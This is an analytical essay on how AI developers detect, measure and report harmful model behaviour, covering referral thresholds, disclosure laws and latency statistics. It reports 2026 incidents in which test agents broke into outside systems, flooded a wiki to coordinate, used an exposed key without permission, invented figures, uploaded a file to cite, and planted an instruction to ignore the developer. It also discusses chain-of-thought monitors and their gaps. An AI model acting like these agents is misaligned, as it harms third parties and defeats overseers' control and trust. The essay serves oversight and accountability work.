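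Tumbler Ridge supports Marple's argument in one respect. OpenAI had seen the violent conversations but probably didn't know that police had taken guns from the user's home, and the police didn't know about the conversations. A referral would have put the two pieces of evidence together. Calo's comparison is weaker, because a therapist who *knows* that someone will get hurt is in a much easier position than a reviewer reading a stranger's chats, who often can't tell a plan from a story.

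OpenAI gives several reasons for setting a high threshold for referring users to the police. Financial Express reports that the company weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the emotional harm of contacting the police without strong evidence. The company also doesn't want to escalate cases where people are fantasising or talking to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites the company's statement to the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

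False accusations are a serious problem because very few people who talk about violence commit it. If one in 1,000 users with worrying conversations would go on to attack someone, referring all 1,000 would send the police to 999 people who wouldn't. That might be acceptable if an officer only made a phone call, but much less so if armed police came to the door.

A lower threshold for referring users to the police could also make people stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 100 dangerous users talk openly to it, and the developer now refers 20 of them. With a lower threshold, the developer would refer 60 if they all kept talking, 30 if half fell silent for fear of the police, and 15 if three-quarters did. In this example, the lower threshold would identify more dangerous users as long as fewer than two-thirds fell silent. Far more people who would never hurt anyone might also fall silent,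 as they might if they knew the chatbot kept notes on their crises.

Reporting every suspicion would also move part of the queue to the police. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. A rule that produced 100 times as many would mean more than 200 a day, and an urgent case that had already waited for review at OpenAI could wait again for review by the police.

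Companies can report some crimes far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral for planned violence requires predicting what someone will do.

Outsiders can't tell how much difference OpenAI's new referral criteria have made. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the figure, so it could be a sharp increase or lower than usual. The figure also doesn't show how many cases investigators considered and rejected.

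OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report early in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* says the report will cover the second half of 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* says updates will follow every six months. A count of referrals would show how often OpenAI contacts the police. To judge whether it contacts them in time, readers would also need to know how long passed between the first alert and the referral, including in cases that reviewers initially closed.

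## Incidents discovered weeks later and the deadlines for reporting them

OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge conversations because an automated system had flagged the account. When an AI agent misbehaves during a developer's own training or testing, there is no customer to complain, and often nobody reads the log at the time. The table covers four cases from 2026 in which agents broke into outside computer systems or filled a website with unwanted posts. Notification is the date the developer told the affected organisation. Empty cells mean the date is unknown.

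| Case | Occurrence | Recognition | Notification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| German wiki posts (OpenAI) | 24 May to 22 June | | | 4 September, by outside researchers |
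| Breaches during tests (Anthropic) | From April | | | 30 July, by Anthropic |

Detection latency was nine days for the Hugging Face attack and nearly eight weeks for the Medicare portal. It can't be calculated for the other two rows because they have no recognition date.

### Outsiders who noticed first

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 24 May OpenAI's agents first wrote to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers with about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to share answers to their tasks with one another. One of the site's moderators, the first person known to have noticed the posts, began deleting them in June, and backup pages appeared in response. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network started browsing the site, and the posting stopped the next day. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective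 later counted roughly 18,000 posts there and on other sites.

The moderator could see the damage but couldn't easily tell who was causing it. Some posts carried names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can pick a username. Nearly all the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which rents computers to many customers. OpenAI could trace the posts much more easily by comparing them with its own logs.

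The visit on 21 June suggests that somebody at OpenAI knew about the posts 28 days after the first one. It doesn't prove this, since an engineer might have followed a strange web address without realising what it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the story came out. Faster detection might not have made the posts public any sooner, because OpenAI regarded them as a research finding about misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits) and had no routine for announcing such findings.

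Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started the investigation on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day. OpenAI doesn't say whether Hugging Face's announcement helped, but a public description of the attack probably made the connection easier.

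The nine-day figure counts from the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before that attack, on 9 July, one of the agents had taken control of a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal. The agents had also been breaking OpenAI's rules for weeks. They first left a message for one another on 12 May and reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack.

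An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal server, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The people who could have kept the tests switched off in July apparently never received the warning, whereas managers had heard the GPT-4o testers' concern before they decided to launch.

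Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months passed between the earliest breach and its disclosure. Without the date on which Anthropic recognised the breaches, it is unclear whether the gap reflects slow detection, slow disclosure or both. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

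### Searching old logs

On 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. No outsider seems to have noticed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs what followed from government emails, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI began that review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that attack, OpenAI might not have found the June breach until much later, if ever.

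Detection latency was at most 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York on 23 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes him calling the way OpenAI notified the agency "unacceptable".

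News outlets reported a delay of 84 days between the breach and the notification email, but they counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, so there may have been little harm to limit. But anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could presumably have exploited it, and a two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia start repairs four weeks earlier.

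OpenAI has published dates for several less serious incidents too. On 15 May, a model looking for revenue figures used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures. OpenAI discovered this ten days later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In another incident, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI took 22 days to discover this, from 18 July to 9 August.

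Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for three of the incidents, which suggests that a single review found them. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This seems to be the incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it.

A search of billions of runs needs a very low false alarm rate. At the 0.4% rate in the earlier example, one billion harmless runs would produce four million false alerts, and a team that reviews 900 a day would need 12 years to read them. At one in a million, there would be 1,000. A developer can get closer to that rate by having a slower model check the alerts before any person does. Searching for something narrow, such as contact with government websites, also reduces false alerts, but it will miss anything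 nobody thought to look for.

For harmful actions that live monitors miss, detection latency depends on how often the developer searches its logs. If it searches every 90 days, even a search that catches everything will find these actions an average of 45 days after they occur. The developer also has to keep its logs between searches, or it will be unable to establish when an action occurred, just as some hacked companies can no longer establish when an intruder arrived.

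OpenAI also used its records to test how a live monitor would have responded to the Hugging Face attack. The company's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI reports that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

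That would have been enough time to stop the tests if the person on call had believed the alert. But the result may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The result also comes without a false alarm rate. A monitor that pages the team 50 times a night would also have caught the attack, but the team might have stopped answering by then.

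OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing removes much of the harm from a slow investigation, because the agents aren't running while staff try to work out what they did.

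### When the legal clock starts

Nearly two-thirds of the 83 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. Reporting deadlines generally don't cover that part of the delay, because they start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
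| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same harms when they involve one of the most capable general-purpose models, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
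| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same list as California's | The developer learns that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to report as soon as they have established that the system caused the harm, or probably did. The deadlines in the table are therefore maximums. This requirement will apply once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The code is voluntary, but it explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI has signed it in full.

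Under a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery, slow detection would have made little difference to compliance in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August. If it had searched its logs a week after the breach, the report would have been due in early July. If it had not searched them until June 2027, it could have reported the breach a year after it happened and still met the deadline.

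It can be hard to tell when a company became aware of an incident. One OpenAI team saw the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July security incident didn't understand its significance. A reporting period for that behaviour started in May if any employee's knowledge counts, or in July if only senior staff's does. The second rule gives more time to a company where bad news reaches senior staff slowly. Staff can also know exactly what happened before deciding whether it meets the legal definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for the California and EU rules, describes investigating an incident and then analysing whether the law requires a report.

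That analysis might well have ended with no duty to report most of the cases in the first table. Article 73 covers systems on the market, whereas the Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches all happened in internal tests. The Next Web observes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

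The Hugging Face attack comes closest to requiring a report. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it to the authorities. Reports under the code don't go to the public, but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. The agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls also resembles the last category on California's list, though a regulator would have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk as well.

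### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. It covers some of the cases the laws leave out. OpenAI published six reports with it, including those on the access key, the uploaded file and the altered summaries. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's concession that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited to combine several incidents into one report.

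Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish a report. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives a target of six business days for incidents that need little further work and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. OpenAI intends to publish reports before it has fully corrected the behaviour they describe.

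These targets are much faster than OpenAI's past practice. If the count had started on Sunday 9 August, when the altered summaries came to light, OpenAI would have published by 17 August under the six-day target or by 25 August under the 12-day one. It published on 16 September. The incidents discovered on 25 May were published after 114 days. If the count starts only when an employee flags an incident or when staff assign it to a track, the target allows more time. If an employee then hesitated for a month before flagging an incident, the figure would leave out that month.

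The most serious cases have no such target. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that incidents affecting a third party go on the "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". All three of OpenAI's cases in the first table affected third parties. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged in the category for large investigations. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before publishing them.

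When an incident involves somebody else's computers, there is good reason to delay publication until the owner has repaired the weakness, because describing it earlier invites others to exploit it. The same risk is a reason to tell the owner immediately, but OpenAI took 29 days to do so after recording the breach. A target for private notification, separate from the one for publication, would have addressed the Medicare delay more directly than the six- and 12-day targets do.

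Under the framework, OpenAI staff choose the track and decide whether an incident is worth disclosing, though the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It warns readers not to treat the reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. A developer that looked harder for incidents would publish more reports, so a rise in their number could reflect better detection or more misalignment.

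### The incentive to look

Starting the reporting deadline when a developer learns of an incident has a weakness, because a developer that never searches its logs has little to report. OpenAI didn't know about the Medicare breach until its review in August, so no such deadline could have started earlier. The review led to an angry response from the prime minister and a government investigation. A less scrupulous company might see that outcome and decide against a review of its own.

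Counting the deadline from first occurrence would make the problem worse. Under a 15-day rule, a developer that discovered the Medicare breach on day 54 would already have been 39 days late. It could report the breach and admit to breaking the law, or say nothing and hope nobody else found out. Counting from when the developer becomes aware of an incident at least lets it report an old one without being penalized for the incident's age.

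Defenders of these laws can reply that the incentive to look for incidents comes from separate monitoring duties. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The EU code asks developers to check sources such as police reports, news stories and social media for signs of serious incidents, and to make it easy for users to report them. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify critical safety incidents.

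Deadlines don't have to be the only safeguard, but developers' other duties are vague about searching old logs and monitoring training and testing, which mattered in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press and reviews of activity as ways to detect an incident. Its section on detection doesn't specify how often old logs will be searched or what share of training and testing will be monitored. The framework applies to internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight. A developer could probably comply with it while leaving a whole class of tests unmonitored, as OpenAI did before July despite spending heavily on monitors elsewhere.

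Outsiders supply some of the missing pressure to look for incidents. If a developer doesn't look, a victim may announce what the developer's agents did before the developer knows about it, as Hugging Face did in July. But this can happen only if the people affected notice something and someone can trace it. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but OpenAI's own investigation traced it to OpenAI's agents. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 83 days.

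Regulators could also look at how old incidents are when developers report them. Under both California's law and the EU code, reports should include the date of the incident, so an authority can work out how long detection took and ask why. It could question a developer that repeatedly reported two-month-old incidents, even if the developer met every deadline.

A firmer rule would set a maximum interval between log searches. If developers had to search every 30 days and report within 15 days, the authorities would learn within 45 days about anything a search caught, as long as the search was quick. If developers also had to notify the owners of affected systems by the same deadline, Services Australia would have heard about its portal by 3 August instead of 10 September. But a developer that wanted to avoid finding incidents could still comply by using a poor monitor, so the regulator would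 need to check the monitor's recall as well as the search date.

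## What latency figures show about a monitoring system

A developer that gets better at finding old incidents can see its average detection latency rise. Suppose 80 incidents occur in a year. A monitor finds 60 of them after two days on average and misses the other 20, so the mean latency is two days. A better monitor finds the same 60 just as quickly and also finds the other 20 after 30 days. The mean is now

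(60 × 2 + 20 × 30) ÷ 80 = 9 days.

The mean latency is more than four times as long, although the developer now stops 20 incidents that would otherwise have continued. A manager who judged the team by the mean would penalise it for searching the logs. OpenAI's review of old agent runs in 2026 found the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, and that one discovery would have raised most averages for the summer.

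Security companies have the same difficulty. Mandiant (2026) reports that the median dwell time in its cases rose by three days in 2025, while the share of intrusions that victims first detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%. It attributes the longer median largely to intruders who are good at staying hidden. Cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers had a median of 122 days. That explanation may well be right, but the median would also rise if victims had started to find old intrusions they used to miss.

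### Incidents that nobody has found yet

An incident that began 29 days ago and is still undetected has a latency of at least 29 days, but its final latency is unknown. Statisticians call such a case censored. A report that leaves out censored cases makes recent detection look faster than it was.

Suppose ten incidents begin every month, and the developer finds five of them after two days and five after 90 days. By the end of June, it has found every incident that began between January and March, and their mean latency is 46 days. It has found only the five quick ones from May, so May's mean is two days. A chart of these means would show latency falling from 46 days to two, even though detection had not changed. By the end of August, the developer will have found the other five incidents from May, and that month's mean will also be 46 days.

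The developer can avoid this false improvement by counting only the incidents it found within a fixed period after first occurrence. It found five of January's incidents within 30 days and five of May's, so there was no improvement. Grouping incidents by month of discovery also avoids the problem, but then a thorough search of old logs makes latency look much worse in the month of the search.

A survival curve shows the share of cases still waiting after each length of time, and it uses the censored cases too. Suppose a developer looks at 100 alerts, 50 raised 30 days ago and 50 raised ten days ago. Reviewers opened 30 from each group within ten days, so 40% were still waiting on day ten. By day 30, they had opened half of the 20 older alerts that remained. The estimated share still waiting after 30 days is therefore 40% × 50% = 20%. The newer alerts count only toward the estimate for the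 first ten days. The estimate assumes that they will wait about as long as the older ones did, which is too optimistic if the queue is growing.

The method works here because the developer has a list of all its alerts, including the unopened ones. It also works for response time, since staff know which recognised incidents they haven't yet contained. It works much less well for detection latency, because a developer has no list of the harmful outputs it hasn't found. If it draws the curve from discovered incidents alone, the share still undetected always falls to zero, because every incident in the data was eventually found. Other statistical methods can correct for slow discoveries missing from recent months' data, but they can't count incidents that nobody will ever find.

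### Averages of a few unequal incidents

One very long case can distort the mean, even when the data include every incident. Anthropic's three faults of 2025 lasted up to 44, 8 and 18 days before the last users got a fix, an average of 23 days. Its three Claude Code faults of 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, an average of 18. The average fell by about a quarter, but without the 44-day routing fault, the 2025 average would be 13 days and the company would seem to have got slower.

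In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), a Google report, Davidovič tested whether such averages can reveal a real improvement in how quickly engineers resolve software failures. He randomly split records of past incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two means. He repeated this many times with new random splits. Incident durations vary so much that the comparison often gave the wrong answer. He concluded that these statistics are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

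In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the simulations, the group whose incidents had been shortened by 10% had the longer mean. *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* reports that only one company, with thousands of incidents, came close to detecting the cut reliably, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Nash points out that a company can get more data for the mean only by having more incidents.

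Averages can also appear to show a trend where there is none. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on a software engineering blog, generated artificial incidents from a distribution with a long-run mean of 15 minutes and averaged them in groups of 25, each representing a month. The monthly mean was about 12 minutes in month three, fell below five by month eight, and jumped in month twelve. The distribution never changed, but a manager would probably have praised the team for the fall and demanded an explanation for the jump. The distribution has an extreme share of very long incidents, and the post offers no evidence that real incidents follow it.

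Replying to this criticism in *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff agrees that companies should drop the mean but argues that they should keep measuring durations. The reply uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives very long incidents less weight. (For the 80 incidents above, it is about four days instead of nine.) The simulated incidents had a median of 70 minutes, and one in 20 lasted more than nine hours. The table shows how often a statistical test detected a real improvement.

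| Incidents in each group | Real reduction in duration | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

At 100 incidents a year, detecting a 10% improvement would take 40 years of data before the change and 40 after it. If durations halved, one year of data on each side would show it clearly. The reply is persuasive for large improvements, but its test uses artificial durations that exactly fit the distribution it assumes, and real data may not fit as well.

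All of these simulations concern the time to resolve software failures, and nobody seems to have repeated them for harmful AI outputs. The problem is probably even harder for AI developers, who have published dates for only a handful of serious incidents, with latencies from a few days to several months. A developer with three incidents a year can't tell from their average latency whether its monitoring has improved, unless the change is very large.

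### Figures that are harder to misread

A developer can describe its incidents better by reporting several figures together. The table uses the same 80 incidents and assumes, for simplicity, that each of the quick ones took exactly two days to find. It also assumes that every incident produces ten harmful outputs a day until staff find it, that they contain it immediately, and that an incident nobody finds lasts 180 days.

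| | Old monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the 80 incidents found) | 75% | 100% |
| Mean latency of those found | 2 days | 9 days |
| Median latency of those found | 2 days | 2 days |
| 90th percentile of those found | 2 days | 30 days |
| Share of all 80 found within 7 days | 75% | 75% |
| Share of all 80 found within 30 days | 75% | 100% |
| Exposure (harmful outputs) | 37,200 | 7,200 |

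The median stays at two days because most incidents are still detected quickly, while the 90th percentile shows the slow detections. The change in recall explains why these now appear in the figures. Exposure, which matters most to users, falls by four-fifths. The share of all incidents found within a fixed time is also a good target for a team, because finding another old incident cannot lower it.

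With the better monitor, slow incidents make up a quarter of the total but produce five-sixths of the harmful outputs. The mean latency is nine days per incident, but about 25 days when incidents are weighted by the number of harmful outputs they produce.

Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, uses service outages to explain this effect, the inspection paradox. If the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts ten hours or more, the operator's mean is just over an hour, but he puts the mean that customers experience at around six hours, which is the average total length of the outage a customer runs into. By the formula he gives, the customer would wait about three hours for it to end, because on average it is already half over. Either way, the operator's mean greatly understates what customers experience. Brooker therefore dislikes trimmed means, which discard the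 longest cases.

None of these figures measures severity. Nash found no meaningful relationship between an incident's duration and its severity, apart from tiny effects at two companies. The same is probably true of AI systems, so a developer should list its most serious incidents individually, with their dates. Medians and high percentiles also don't solve the problem of small samples. According to jabenninghoff's summary, Davidovič found that the median and the 95th percentile were poor at detecting improvements too.

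The mean is still popular. In a Google (2026) podcast recorded at a conference for operations engineers, two guests complained that a keynote speaker had brought it back. One of them, Colette Alexander, said that an incident lasting weeks may barely affect a business while one lasting ten minutes does great damage. De Vesine and Luck warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that simple metrics for rare events also create perverse incentives. For instance, a team with a target for mean latency can meet it by choosing a later date for first occurrence.

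### Finding the weak part of the system

The separate intervals are more useful than the total for deciding what to repair. Each pattern below suggests a weakness but also has another plausible explanation.

| Pattern | Likely weakness | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users repeatedly report the harm before any alert | The monitor doesn't cover that kind of harm | The monitor stops most cases itself, so users see only the ones it misses |
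| Alerts come early but recognition comes late | Too few reviewers, or poor triage | Reviewers read the alerts promptly but had too little evidence to act |
| Signal delay is long in long conversations | The monitor judges each turn separately | Investigators chose too early a date for first occurrence |
| Recognition is quick but containment is slow | Poor tools for rolling back a change | Staff couldn't agree on whether to roll it back |

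Suppose a monitor blocks 950 of 1,000 dangerous answers about medicines, and users report five of the remaining 50. Users were first to detect all five reported incidents, but the monitor's recall is 95%. To find out whether there is a gap in coverage, the developer should count what the monitor blocked as well as what it missed, and run the reported conversations through it again. If all five score very low, the monitor probably can't detect that type of answer. If they score just below the threshold, a small adjustment may be enough. A few cases also aren't enough to establish a pattern. If users and the monitor were equally likely to detect an incident first, users would be first three times in a row one time in eight.

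Late recognition is easier to explain if the system records when a reviewer first opens each alert. A two-day wait before anyone opens the alert suggests a backlog in the queue, while a two-day wait between opening and accepting it suggests weak evidence or an unclear rule. The same is true of user reports. More reviewers might not have helped Anthropic much in August 2025, because the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

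For long conversations, the developer can run a conversation-level monitor over the stored log and compare it with the turn-level classifier. If the conversation-level monitor raises an alarm at turn 40 and the turn-level classifier at turn 180, judging each turn alone delayed detection by 140 turns, provided that both have the same false alarm rate. If both raise an alarm near turn 180, the clear evidence may have come late, and reviewers who haven't seen the ending should check the date of first occurrence. Counting the delay in turns as well as days helps because a user who writes once a week can produce a long delay in days from only a few messages.

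Slow decisions can delay containment, as can slow tools. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, staff spent most of the delay deciding whether to reverse the change, so a faster rollback would have saved little time. A faster rollback would have helped OpenAI more with GPT-4o, because the rollback took about half of the response time. A developer can measure the speed of its tools separately by timing the rollback of a harmless change.

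### Planting known examples

A developer can test its monitoring without waiting for a real incident. Staff write harmful conversations, insert them into the stream that the monitor checks, and record when each one goes in, when the monitor raises an alert, and when a reviewer accepts the alert as real. Because the developer knows about every planted conversation, it can count the misses and plot a valid survival curve.

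The test should include cases that are likely to be detected slowly, such as conversations in less common languages, harm that builds over 100 turns, and examples planted on a Saturday night. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may treat them differently. But someone must be able to identify the planted cases before a reviewer calls the police, and to remove them from the statistics on real harm.

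Tests with planted examples need to be fairly large. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 examples, its recall on such examples is probably between 83% and 94%. If the 100 are split evenly among ten kinds of harm, the ten examples of each kind are too few to reliably distinguish a recall of 70% from one of 90%.

The main weakness of these tests is that staff can plant only harms they have thought of. A monitor trained on the same team's idea of a dangerous conversation may flag every planted example and still miss harms in real conversations. The test results are therefore likely to be better than the monitor's performance in real use. Staff can make the tests more realistic by adapting examples from conversations that users reported and the monitor missed.

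### Replaying past incidents

Replaying an old incident is more realistic because the harmful outputs came from real use. The developer runs its current monitor on the stored log in the original order, without giving it access to later messages, and records when the first alert would have come. OpenAI tested its current monitors on the Hugging Face attack in much the same way.

OpenAI had already used that attack to improve the monitors, which may have made the result look better than it should. A developer with ten past incidents could avoid this by tuning the monitor on nine, replaying the tenth, and repeating this until each incident had been left out once. The developer should also run the monitor on ordinary logs from the same weeks to see how many false alarms staff would have received alongside the useful alert.

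A replay measures signal delay but not recognition delay, because the people running it already know that the incident was real and cannot reproduce the doubts of the person who would have read the first alert. A replay also covers only incidents that somebody eventually found.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. A developer can use the same method with two lists of incidents, one from user reports and the other from automated alerts:

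estimated total = (incidents users reported × incidents the monitor flagged) ÷ incidents on both lists.

Suppose users reported 40 incidents in a year and the monitor flagged 60, with 24 on both lists. The monitor caught 24 of the 40 that users reported, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so users and the monitor both missed about 24. With lists this short, the total could be from about 80 to 120.

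The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to flag an incident whether or not a user reported it. This is often false, and the resulting error can be large in either direction.

Suppose there are 200 incidents. Half are obvious, and the monitor flags 90% of these while users report 60%. The other half are subtle, and the monitor and the users each catch 10%. If chance alone determines the overlap within each half, the monitor flags 100 incidents, users report 70, and 55 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 127. The developer would conclude that both the monitor and the users had missed about 12 incidents, when the true number is 85.

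Now suppose that half of the 200 incidents involve people who want the harmful reply. The monitor flags 80 of these and users report none. The other 100 involve bad advice. The monitor flags ten of these and users report 30, with three on both lists. Combining the two kinds gives 90 flagged, 30 reported and three on both lists, so the formula estimates 900 incidents (90 × 30 ÷ 3) instead of 200. Calculating each kind separately corrects the estimate for bad advice (10 × 30 ÷ 3 = 100), but the method can't estimate deliberate misuse because users never report it.

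A monitor that blocks replies causes a similar problem, because users can't report outputs they never see. The developer should therefore include only the harmful outputs that reached users.

The most reliable second list comes from a random sample of conversations that people read in full, whether or not the monitor flagged them. Random selection makes the two lists independent. It also requires a lot of reading. If one reply in 2,000 is harmful, reviewers must read 10,000 replies to find about five. User reports take far less work to collect, so a developer might use them for a rough estimate and save random samples for the harms it worries about most.

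### What developers publish

Developers' transparency reports consist mostly of counts. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI lists 620 government requests for user data that didn't seek the content of conversations, 146 that did, and 28 emergency requests, alongside its reports of child abuse material. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. The total number of bans doesn't show how quickly they came, because each ban adds one whether it came a minute or six months after the first harmful output.

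European rules have made transparency reports more detailed. Since July 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online services to report in a common format that covers the amount of content removed, the accuracy of automated moderation, account terminations and moderation staff (European Commission, 2025). Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. Its overview describes classifiers that detect violations in real time and a system for user reports, but doesn't give detection times. OpenAI describes its report under the Act as covering government orders, user notices, complaints, automated tools and human moderators.

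None of these published counts and descriptions gives a detection latency. The nearest equivalent on other online services is how long they take to answer a complaint. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, publishes the median number of hours it took to respond to notices or act on them, measured from the notice. If an illegal post stays up for a year and Automattic removes it five hours after the first complaint, the figure for that case is five hours.

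The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because its search function has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, Search Engine Journal reported. Services of that size must publish their moderation data twice a year instead of once, according to the European Commission, so OpenAI will soon have to report more often. More frequent counts still won't show how long harmful outputs went undetected.

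The public evidence on latency comes from accounts of individual incidents, which aren't a representative sample. Some became public because a victim or journalist found them first, and others because developers chose to disclose them. Their average latency might be much longer than that of routine cases, which rarely get a published timeline, or shorter than the true average if the slowest cases remain undiscovered.

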